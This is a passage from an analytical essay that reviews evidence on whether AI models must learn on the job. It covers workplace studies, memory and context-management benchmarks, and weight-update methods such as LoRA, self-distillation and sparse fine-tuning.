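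Four pairs of times can't establish this. No task in the table took a maintainer more than 20 minutes except one that took 235, and that one has no contractor time. The table therefore has no comparison for long projects, where not knowing why a team rejected an approach could waste weeks. The contractor who changed the statistical procedure did not produce acceptable work, so the real gap on that task is larger than 93 minutes. All the tasks came from one repository, and its maintainers may have been better programmers than the contractors. The comparison shows that a competent outsider can be many times slower than an insider, even in software, where so much is written down. It doesn't give a typical figure for programmers, let alone for other occupations.

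The AI models had the opposite problem from the contractors. According to Kwa and colleagues, they knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. They failed to add the comments in about 30 attempts, although a maintainer could do it in five minutes. These were models from 2024, so their failures matter mainly for what they had in common. Maintainers can keep accumulating context for years. The developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's trial of AI coding tools, had worked on their repositories for five years on average.

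### An assistant that passed on know-how

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) offers evidence on whether other people can use what experienced workers have learned. It studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, comparing those who had it with those still waiting. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The 2023 version of the paper reported a 14% average gain and a 34% gain for novices and low-skilled workers.

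They suggest that the assistant had picked up the habits of good agents from records of past conversations and passed them on to newcomers. That would explain why the best agents gained so little, since the assistant mostly suggested what they would have done anyway. It also supports Patel's premise, because the good agents must have had useful knowledge that newcomers lacked, and a fair amount of it presumably came from handling calls. But some of the gain may not have come from know-how, because the assistant also improved agents' English, which would help a newcomer at any company.

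The result is awkward for the rest of Patel's argument. Agents had learned these habits over months of dealing with customers, yet a system with no experience of the job could learn at least some of them from transcripts. A company that can train a model on what its employees have already learned has less need for a model that learns on the job. Support work is unusually suited to this because thousands of agents face similar problems, and their work produces a written record of what they said and often of whether it solved the problem. Patel's editors leave behind finished transcripts, but not the reasons for each cut. Even in support, when the product changes, somebody has to work out the new answers before there is any record to learn from.

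An AI assistant also does not always pass on what matters. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. AI improved agents' interactions with customers but did not help them resolve more of the underlying problems, and it disrupted the work of the top performers. The paper contrasts this kind of customer service with the longer and more complex technical support in the earlier study.

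### Young and experienced workers since ChatGPT

If AI cannot easily replace what people learn at work, its spread should hurt newcomers more than experienced workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found this pattern in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, or how far LLMs could take over or speed up their tasks, and compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

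Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations therefore ended 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms had hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, and young people had left those jobs at a lower rate than before.

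The original 2025 version, which the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes, suggested that AI replaces "book-learning" more easily than the "idiosyncratic tips and tricks that accumulate with experience". The 2026 revision includes a rough test of this idea, which rates each occupation's codified knowledge mainly by the education required and its tacit knowledge mainly by the experience and on-the-job training required. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those with more tacit knowledge. After adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant, but the result for tacit knowledge is.

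Education also poses the most serious challenge to the main finding. Young workers' employment growth differs by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but by only 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat these figures as the ends of a range. The smaller is the better estimate if the pandemic harmed graduates' prospects for reasons unrelated to AI, and the larger is better if AI is replacing what graduates learn at university.

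Some of the decline also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 points of their roughly 30-point fall since the mid-2020 peak only reversed that boom. Other researchers, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, attribute much of the pattern to remote work, although a 15-point gap remains in the payroll data after adjusting for it. In the American Community Survey, which is national, the gap from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points, and possibly zero, compared with 13 in the payroll sample. The payroll study presents its findings as early indicators and does not claim that AI caused the decline.

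Even if AI did cause it, the study would only weakly support Patel's premise, because it groups workers by age rather than by time with their employer. A 45-year-old who joined last month counts as experienced. Older workers' advantage could therefore come from general skill, which a developer might train into a model. Firms also find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, so a firm that needed fewer staff might hire fewer graduates even if its older employees had no special knowledge.

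### Where learning after hiring matters most

Together, the studies suggest asking how much of what a worker learns in a job is specific to the employer, how much of it is written down, and how long it takes to learn. The entries below are rough judgements, informed by the evidence above where it covers similar work.

| Job | Particular to the employer | Written down or recorded | Time to learn |
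|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen installer | Little | Little, as much of it is manual skill | About a year |
| Tax accountant | Some, such as a client's affairs | Most, in laws, guidance and old returns | Years, mostly in earlier jobs or training |
| Technical support agent | Some, such as a product's usual faults | Most, in past conversations | Months |
| Maintainer of a large codebase | Much | The code, but only some of the reasons behind it | Months or years |
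| Video editor for one channel | Much, such as the owner's taste | Finished videos, but few of the reasons | About six months |
| Manager of long-standing client accounts | Much | Little beyond contracts and emails | Years |

The account manager fits Patel's premise best. Learning which client needs a phone call before a price rise takes years, and that knowledge is useless to most other firms and may never appear in an email. The tax accountant needs at least as much training, but most of it would be useful at any practice, and much of it is in print. A long apprenticeship is therefore poor evidence that a job requires learning on the job in Patel's sense. The length of training matters more when only local knowledge is counted, because a model that lacks five years' worth of it may be unusable, while one that lacks two days' worth is a nuisance.

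A job title is only a rough guide to how much a worker must learn after being hired. In the Danish survey, broad occupation groups explained only about 6% of the variation between firms in how long a beginner needs. An accountant at a large practice may find a written procedure for everything, while one at a family business may have to learn from the owner which invoices can wait.

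## Learning from context and written notes

An AI bookkeeper could learn which of a family business's invoices can wait if its harness saved what the owner said, without any change to the model's weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely takes this approach, treating continual learning as a problem of managing context. If managing context works well enough, Patel's second premise is false for models already on sale.

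### Five ways to keep one remark

Suppose the owner tells the bookkeeper in March that the printer can wait sixty days to be paid because he is her brother, except in December, when he needs the money for his taxes. The bookkeeper has to know this nine months later.

The simplest method is for the harness to give the model the whole history with each request. For every token in that history, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, each layer compares a new list, the query, with all the stored keys and mixes the values in proportion to how well their keys match, a process called attention. The owner's remark stays in the context window word for word until the window fills up, but the model can overlook it among hundreds of thousands of other tokens.

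If the model summarises a full context window, as Claude Code does, the summary would probably keep "the printer's bills can wait" but might drop the exception for December. The model cannot recover that exception once the original text is gone. The losses also compound, so if each summary kept 90% of the details that mattered, ten summaries in a row would keep about 35%.

A model can also keep a notes file, but it has to guess which details will matter months later. Notes also go out of date. If the brother sells the printing business, a model relying on the old note will pay the new owner late until someone corrects the note.

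Retrieval systems store many short memories and load only a few at a time. Software extracts facts from each conversation, turns each fact into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and later loads the ones closest in meaning to the current task. The store can be far larger than any context window, but the software can fail to extract a remark from the conversation or fail to find it later. For example, when asked to plan December's payments, it may not load a relevant memory about the owner's brother, because the request and the memory may not be close in meaning.

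Finally, an agent can save skills, which are reusable procedures written as instructions or code. The agent then doesn't have to work out a procedure again, but the skill may leave out the circumstances in which the procedure was right. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a series of code repairs from several recurring task families. An instruction learned from one family could make the agent worse at the others. When the agent loaded only skills from the family it was working on, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In another experiment, with 27 randomly ordered series, this method beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, which means that the shared memory did slightly worse than never updating.

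Other results are more encouraging. In *Continual Learning, Not Training* (2025), a system built on the small model GPT-5-mini worked through 98 tasks about a simulated cyberattack, saving guidance as it went. It used a third fewer tokens on the last 38 tasks than on the first 25, with about the same success rate. It may have used fewer tokens partly because the later tasks were easier, but the saved guidance also raised accuracy from 28% to 41% on a different attack. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models and found that every form of memory beat having none. Adding a separate memory system to a harness that already kept its own notes helped less reliably, and lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

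### Six months of work in tokens

With a long enough context window, a model would not have to choose what to keep. Suppose an office worker spends three hours a day in conversation, at 150 words a minute, and two hours reading, at 200 words a minute. Over 125 working days, or about six months, that comes to 3.4 million words of speech and 3 million of text. At 1.3 tokens per word, the total is about 8.3 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window more than eight times. The speech alone would come to about 8.8 million tokens a year, close to the estimate of 10 million for an active speaker, such as a teacher, in a reply to *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*.

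A video editor would need far more. If a model turned each second of footage into 250 tokens, four hours of viewing a day would add 450 million tokens in six months.

The cost of a long window comes largely from the stored keys and values. For each token, they take up

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Heads are parts of a layer, and each keeps its own keys and values. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. Multiplying these together with the factor of 2 gives 327,680 bytes, the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel cited.

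A million tokens would then take up 328 gigabytes, and six months of work would take up 2.7 terabytes. Storing those six months would require 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed for the model itself. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the chips would cost $45 an hour, which is more than many office workers earn. The model would also have to read all the stored data for every token it produced.

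This cost can fall. Some newer designs store several times less data per token, the harness can move the data to cheaper storage between requests, and many copies of a bookkeeper at one firm could share the same history. But with ordinary attention, the data keeps growing for as long as the job lasts. *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention* (McDermott, 2026) considers replacing ordinary attention with a fixed-size network that trains on the text as it arrives. Current versions either have too little capacity or take a lot of compute to update.

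People don't remember six months of conversation word for word either. A notes file of 20,000 tokens would hold about one token for every 400 the worker heard or read in that time, which might be enough if it contained the right information. How well models choose what to keep, and whether they use it, may therefore matter more than the size of the context window.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on series of related problems in six domains: fixing bugs in two codebases, querying an unfamiliar database, forecasting furniture sales, estimating survival from studies of a fictional disease, mapping radio transmitters, and playing poker against opponents with fixed habits. Each series has a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working through the problems. Domain experts checked that the tasks were realistic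 and that experience should help. The benchmark compares stateful runs with stateless ones, in which the system starts each problem with no memory of the earlier ones.

In the database series, a system answers 40 questions and may run up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A correct answer after three queries scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and a wrong answer scores 0. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products, so a system that remembers these details needs fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration changes some of the tables, and the system has to identify what knowledge is out of date.

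Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.05 out of 40 in its stateful runs and 8.20 in its stateless run, a gain of 13.85. To compare series with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room the system had to improve:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless) = 13.85 / (40 − 8.20) = 43.6%

Sonnet 4.6 with plain context had the highest average normalised gain across the six domains, at only 25.4%. Plain context means that the system kept its whole history in the context window. The table shows the three models that the researchers tested with more than one kind of memory.

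| Model | Plain context | Notepad | Mem0, which retrieves memories | ACE, which revises a playbook | Coding agent, which summarises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | – | – | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – | – | – |

Plain context matched or beat the dedicated memory systems with two of the three models. ACE, one of the memory systems, was the most expensive method. A full run cost about $63, compared with $18 for plain context with the same model. But many of the differences in performance are within the margins of error, which reach ±9 points for GPT-5.4 with plain context. The series are also short, at 12 to 120 problems each, which favours a method that keeps everything. After six months in a job, the history would no longer fit in the context window, and a good system for keeping notes might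 do better.

In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 systems, although the company's other leaderboards included much newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody has published results for the current generation of models. The leaderboard's figures also differ somewhat from those in the paper. GPT-5.4 gains 22.4% with Mem0, 18.9% with plain context and 15.6% with a notepad, and the notepad gain is twice the paper's figure. Plain context's lead over memory systems is therefore less secure than the paper suggests.

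These gains refute the strictest reading of premise 2, since frozen models kept some of what they learned and performed better as a result. But they don't show how far the models fall short of people. No one could reach a normalised gain of 100%, because in the database series that would mean answering even the first question correctly without looking at the data. Snorkel AI is working on human baselines for some of the series. If experienced analysts gained 30%, the models would seem to learn nearly as well as people, whereas a gain of 80% would support Patel.

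The failures came more from using experience poorly than from forgetting it. In the sales series, one system had several years of experience to draw on but mostly reacted to the latest result. After its forecasts scored 0.945, it concluded that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York and cut its forecast to about 228 a year for the next five years. When its score slipped to 0.936, it concluded that it had predicted too few and raised its next forecast from 321 to 580.

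In the survival series, a system with a notepad had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients from a study that lacked the data to identify 28 of them. The system had been shown relevant evidence in earlier studies but didn't use it. It treated the 28 groups as part of some other study and gave them all the same estimate, which received almost no credit.

Experience can make a system perform worse. Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) over 120 hands of poker when it had a notepad, but 317 when it played each hand with no memory of the others. It won 340 with earlier hands in its context and no notepad, so the problem seems to be what it wrote down or how it used its notes. Asawa and colleagues also saw systems keep relying on mistaken early assumptions after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

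To see what kind of learning produced the gains, the researchers separated the first problem after each change of conditions from the problems that followed. Success on the first problem depends on knowledge from before the change, while later ones give the system a chance to adapt. GPT-5.4 with plain context gained almost nothing on these first problems. It learned by repeated exposure to the same conditions and lost much of the benefit when they changed. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried more knowledge across the changes but adapted less well to new information. A good employee has to carry over old knowledge and adapt to new information, for example when a familiar client appoints a new finance director.

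### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, covers a much wider range of work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 roles. Each task has five levels, which are assignments that build on one another. One task is for an engineer who maintains an old processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the company's chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares the security review and writes a notice for customers who already own the chips. Agents keep their notes and skills across levels and tasks.

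An agent passes a level by meeting every item on a checklist. It must pass each level to reach the next, and any levels it doesn't reach count as failures. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, cleared 42.2% of the 600 levels when it could submit its work only once. In a second trial, agents that failed a level were told which broad category of the checklist they had failed and could revise their work once. Claude Code then cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five levels in 28 tasks. Across all 17 combinations of model and harness, feedback and revision raised the share of levels cleared by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

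It is hard to tell from these scores how much the agents learned and how much they could already do. In the second trial, the median system passed level 1 in 62.5% of tasks but level 5 in only 8.3%. Forgetting could cause this decline, but so could the test's design, because one failure ends the task and the average checklist grows from 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5. An agent that learned nothing and got each item right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 57% of first levels but only 33% of the fifth levels it reached.

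In the second trial, the agents' median pass rate on tasks still in progress rose from 55% at level 2 to 80% at level 5. This might be a sign of learning, but it might also be a selection effect, because the tasks in which an agent reaches level 5 are the ones that suit it best. Often only a handful of tasks got that far.

The 5.3-point rise is also hard to interpret. A second attempt helps even without learning, since an agent that passes half the time by luck would pass three quarters of the time with two attempts. The feedback also concerns the assignment the agent has just failed, so using it does not show that the agent will do better on the next one. The exam includes no matched run with wiped notes to test whether learning caused the rise.

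Scores on the exam depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. The same six models completed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent but only 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better use of saved experience may explain part of the difference, but the harness also runs the tools and manages what the model sees within each assignment. Newer models did not reliably score higher. With feedback, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 30.7% of levels, compared with 33.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash in the same harness.

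### Changing only the experience

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a matched comparison using a game in which a model asks up to 20 questions to uncover the hidden explanation of a strange story. Some attempts came after six other stories, each followed by its solution and a record of good questions, and others had no preparation. The earlier solutions were useless for the new story, so any benefit had to come from learning how to ask questions.

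After practice, Qwen 3.6 Plus improved from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. It was the only one of five models with a gain clearly above zero, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly lower. All five did far better on the earlier stories, when they also had hints about the story they were solving. The solutions to those stories stayed in the context window, but they did not make up for the missing hints.

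In another part of AhaBench, models had to learn a computation from one example and apply it to new inputs. Qwen solved 94% of the new problems when the example came with an explanation and working code, but 6% when it came with only the correct answer. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 78% and 34%. Feedback at work is often closer to just an answer. A client rejects a video or approves a budget without explaining how to get the right result next time, so a model that records only the outcome may have little information it can use on the next task.

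AhaBench also had models run a vending business for a simulated year. At each decision, the models saw a short summary of up to eight recent steps. In the version without special incidents, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished with a profit of $495, but its running profit averaged −$10 over the year because it recovered late. An employer would care about those months of losses, which the final balance doesn't show.

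AgentCL, another benchmark from 2026, tests memory and the ability to combine lessons from separate tasks. It uses controlled series of tasks in coding, online research and language reasoning, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which applies a similar approach to machine-learning experiments. Repeating similar tasks does not test the ability to combine lessons. A bookkeeper, for example, may learn a client's payment habits in one assignment and a new tax rule in another, then need both to plan the client's year.

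### Whether a frozen model can learn a new field

In most of these tests, a model has to learn new facts and habits in a field it already knows. De Wynter (2026) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that learning from context is learning in the mathematical sense, although it relies on prior knowledge and the examples in the prompt. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that learning from context can take a model much beyond that prior knowledge. He wrote *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* in March 2026, partly in response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had suggested that longer context might be enough.

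Byrnes imagines a program learning the Atari game Breakout by RL. It starts with random moves and improves over a million steps by changing its weights. A developer trains a transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, to predict the program's moves throughout this process, then freezes the transformer's weights. Byrnes expects that the transformer could not keep improving beyond what it had seen the program do. To do so, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only the temporary calculations that its own fixed weights allow. An imitator with unlimited computing power could discover the program's learning method and run it, but a real transformer can only find the closest imitation it can compute. Byrnes accepts that context can mimic a few weight updates, as in the line-fitting research that Karpathy recalled, but does not think it can mimic long, open-ended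 learning.

In the replies, he proposed training an LLM on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asking questions that go beyond them. He predicted that the model would fail because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and within that pass a later layer cannot send anything back to an earlier one. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A student learns these ideas one after another over weeks, while her brain changes, but a model with frozen weights would have to reconstruct the whole chain each time it produced a token.

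One commenter objected that models can write things down. A token produced by the last layer goes back into the first, so a model that reasons in writing can take many more steps than it has layers. It could work out what a matrix is and write an explanation that suits it. The stored keys and values for that explanation would serve much the same purpose as updated weights. RL could reward models for writing useful explanations and for noticing when an explanation hasn't helped.

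Byrnes answered that such an explanation is only another page of the textbook, which the model still reads "with fresh eyes" at every token. He argued that if no textbook could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a reader who knows none of the background, the model could not write one for itself. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this but thought further scaling could plausibly produce a messy, inefficient version that works. Another commenter blamed transformers rather than imitation. A network that carried a large, changing memory from one token to the next could in principle keep learning, though how to train it is an open question.

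Nobody has run the linear algebra test, according to Byrnes, and it would require training a new model from scratch. Researchers could get some evidence without that training by testing an existing model on a textbook of invented mathematics, with chains of definitions 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps long. If Byrnes is right, accuracy will collapse beyond a certain length, however many notes the model takes. If good notes kept increasing that length, the evidence would favor the commenter's view. Patel's observation that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems already suggests that frozen models can build long chains of new results, although they start from concepts that were in their training data.

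Even if Byrnes is right, there may be many jobs his objection doesn't apply to. One reader pointed out that ten years ago the same reasoning would have ruled out a frozen network doing eight hours of a programmer's work in unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that this hardly counts as learning, because someone who had read two billion lines of code could do it by recombining what they knew. Much of what a new bookkeeper learns is also a recombination of existing knowledge. The model already has the concepts of brothers, invoices and December taxes, and only has to retain how they fit together at this firm.

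The objection is stronger where years of practice give people ideas they did not have when they started. Byrnes imagines the linear algebra student sending her finished notes back in time to herself before the course. The notes would not help her much, because she would still need weeks to learn what they meant.

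## Learning by updating the model itself

Byrnes's student comes to understand linear algebra because her brain changes over several weeks. Developers can also change a model by training it further on what happens at work. If such training produced an assistant that kept getting better at one firm's work without losing its other abilities, Patel's second premise would be false. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which can happen even in a model with two weights.

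### How a new lesson erases an old one

Suppose a model takes in two numbers, multiplies each by its own weight and adds the results. With both weights at 1, the input (1, 1) gives 2, which is correct. The developer now wants the input (1, 0) to give 3, but it gives 1. The second weight has no effect on this answer because it is multiplied by zero, so training changes only the first weight, raising it to 3. The input (1, 0) then gives 3, but (1, 1) gives 4 instead of 2.

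The model could have learned both examples, since weights of 3 and −1 give both correct answers. Training on the two together would find those weights, but training on the second alone doesn't, because nothing in it penalises errors on the first. LLMs have billions of weights, but each contributes to many abilities, so training only on new examples damages earlier learning in the same way.

Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, which researchers call replay. But a firm that adapts another company's model rarely has the original training data, and the amount of material to replay grows as the model keeps learning on the job.

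A network that trains for long enough can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn anything new. In many networks, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. If training makes the sum negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero, and corrections no longer reach its weights. Richard Sutton gave Sequoia Capital a more general explanation, that ordinary training gives a network random weights only once, at the start, and gradually uses up the variety they provide. Freezing weights prevents forgetting but can worsen the loss of plasticity, because it leaves less of the network able to learn.

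### Twenty facts, one at a time

The way to limit the damage with the least compute is to freeze the original model and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains two thin matrices and adds their product to one of the model's large matrices. A large matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds 67 million weights. At rank 16, one thin matrix has 16 columns and the other has 16 rows, so together they hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 weights, or 0.4% as many. The publication Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for small changes but could not turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

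O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested whether such changes accumulate. They taught twenty invented facts to Qwen3, a small open model with 4 billion weights. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a new adapter on each fact and merged it into the model before teaching the next. Then they asked questions that required the model to use the earlier facts, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

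After learning twenty facts one at a time, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 if its training material for each fact was the same statement in two formats. It answered 46% correctly if it had trained on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

This difference came almost entirely from how the researchers taught the later facts. In a second experiment, they taught one fact and then ten more. The model correctly answered 8% or 9% of questions about the first fact if they taught the later ten by repetition, however they had taught the first, and 44% to 48% if they taught the later ten with varied examples. At work, whether a model remembers one lesson could depend on how well someone prepares the lessons that follow.

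Much of what the model seemed to have forgotten was still there. In 54 cases after training by repetition, it failed every question about an earlier fact. Yet it typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given a sentence stating that fact. In about two thirds of its answers in these cases, it gave the newest fact instead. For example, a model that has just learned about a new supplier might mention that supplier when asked about an old one. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the older facts. They also warn that varied examples may have helped partly by changing the weights less.

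The original model scored 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt, though under a more lenient marking scheme. Twenty sentences fit easily into a context window, so notes are clearly better for a list this short. Any advantage of weight updates would have to be on knowledge that is too extensive for notes or too hard to put into words, and this experiment tested neither.

### Learning while staying close to the old model

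Reinforcement learning (RL) tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. *RL's Razor* compared the two at equal accuracy on the new task and found that models forgot more the further their output probabilities on that task moved from the original model's, regardless of the training method. RL tends to move them less because it reinforces answers the model already gives.

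The standard measure of this movement is the KL divergence. One version averages the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, weighting each answer by its new probability. Suppose a model answers a client's question in one acceptable way 60% of the time, in another 30% of the time, and wrongly 10% of the time. RL that rewards both good answers could raise their probabilities to 67% and 33%, a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. Supervised training on examples that all use the second way would raise that answer from 30% to 100%, a divergence of ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. Both models now always answer correctly, but the second has moved about eleven times as far. If the client accepts only the second way, however, the firm needs the larger move.

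Karpathy's complaint that RL learns little from each attempt applies here too. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that RL learns a fixed number of bits from each attempt, however long the attempt is. Suppose an AI bookkeeper has to learn which of 1,000 account codes a client uses. It would need about 500 guesses on average if the only feedback were "right" or "wrong", but the client could tell it the code in one sentence.

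Self-distillation is meant to disturb a model's existing abilities as little as RL does, while giving it richer feedback. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees a question with an expert's answer, while the student sees only the question and writes its own answer. At every token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student gets detailed corrections on its own work without anyone having to design a score.

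Self-distillation relies on the model's ability to learn from context. In a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of problems unaided and 100% when acting as the teacher. The teacher also diverged less from the original model (0.68) than a model did after supervised training (1.26). When researchers used self-distillation to teach one model science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, the model kept each skill while learning the next. With supervised training, earlier skills declined as soon as training on the next one began.

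Shenfeld and colleagues also used articles about natural disasters in 2025 to teach a model with about 7 billion weights about events that happened after its original training. They tested it with direct questions about facts in the articles and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, all details right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
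| No new training | 0% | 0% |
| Further pre-training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its context window | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation performed nearly as well as a retrieval system that always found the right article, which real systems don't always do. It used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised training and took about four times as long. Its advantage also depends on the strength of the model. On science questions with a 3-billion-weight model, it did worse than supervised training, but it beat supervised training by 4 points at 7 billion weights and 7 points at 14 billion. If that trend continues, today's much larger models should benefit more.

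In the twenty-fact experiment, by contrast, distillation on the model's own answers preserved only 27% to 31% of accuracy on earlier facts, while supervised training on varied examples preserved 46%. The two results are compatible because Shenfeld and colleagues taught the disaster facts in one batch and tested successive lessons with three broad skills. Getting one correction a day from a client is more like the twenty-fact experiment.

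The method also needs expert demonstrations. Patel has many in his editors' finished transcripts, but a client who rejects a report doesn't provide one. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method that gives the teacher feedback, such as error messages, instead of an expert's answer. Shenfeld and colleagues list learning from ordinary user conversations as future work, and report that the model still loses some earlier abilities.

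*Towards Continual Learning* (October 2026) addresses forgetting more directly. It freezes the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly and trains the rest. Supervised training concentrates its changes in those strongest directions, while RL largely avoids them. The method nearly eliminated forgetting in large models and worked better as models and datasets grew.

That would be a major advance for a developer who wants to add a skill to a finished model. Whether it would preserve a lesson learned last week is less clear, because training would have stored that lesson in the directions that remain free to change. O'Neill and colleagues tried to keep successive lessons separate by penalising overlap between each new adapter and the earlier ones. The overlap fell by more than half, but accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was 47% with the penalty and 44% without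 it, a difference too small to show a benefit.

RL may still be the better choice when facts change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found in its experiments that online RL, which keeps training as new experience arrives, adapted most effectively to updated knowledge but was sensitive to noisy rewards. Employers' feedback is often noisy. For example, a manager may approve a report on Friday that she would have sent back on Monday.

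### Deciding which weights to change

A third weight would have let the developer avoid the mistake in the two-weight model. Suppose the old input is (1, 1, 0), the new one is (1, 0, 1), and the weights are 1, 1 and 0. Training on the new input raises the first and third weights equally until the answer is 3, leaving weights of 2, 1 and 1. The old input then gives 3 instead of 2. If the developer freezes the first weight, training raises only the third, to 2, and both answers are right.

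Sparse memory fine-tuning applies this idea to a network with a large bank of memory slots. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, 2026) explains that the method ranks the slots by how active they are on the new material compared with ordinary text, then changes only those near the top. A lesson about Zorvathine would then alter slots that hardly anything else uses.

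They doubt that this works beyond narrow subjects, because networks generalise by using the same features for many purposes. In the three-weight model, the first weight affects both inputs, so freezing it keeps the new lesson from spoiling the old answer but also keeps it from improving related answers. An AI bookkeeper that stored "this client pays late in December" in a completely separate place might never use it when planning the firm's cash flow.

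Other designs update different parts of a model at different speeds. Google's Titans adds a small memory network that keeps training while the model reads, with the main model frozen. The memory network changes most when the text is surprising, that is, when the prediction error calls for a large correction, and old material gradually fades from it. A simpler kind of test-time training keeps training an ordinary transformer on the text it is reading. Both methods compress what they read, and O'Neill and Partridge note that the simpler one is worse at finding one exact detail in a long text. A model that learned the printer's habits this way might retain that he is flexible about payment but lose the exception for December.

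Surprise can also be a misleading guide to what a model should learn. One method reduces forgetting by weakening updates that contradict the model's high-confidence predictions. But O'Neill and Partridge object that the model needs to learn some of this contradictory information, such as who the president is after a country elects a new one.

Google's Nested Learning generalises the idea of learning at different speeds. Some layers change quickly as new information arrives, while others change slowly and preserve what the model already knows. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but its versions had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, and Google did not test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less", and the lead researcher, Ali Behrouz,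 doubted that it was enough for continual learning.

### Models that prepare their own lessons

O'Neill and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to write the varied examples that preserved earlier facts. In SEAL, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2025, the model writes its own training material. It turns a passage into notes or implications, trains on them and takes a test. RL then rewards the notes that led to better scores, so the model learns to write notes it can learn more from. This is close to the nightly review that Karpathy imagined, but the model still forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

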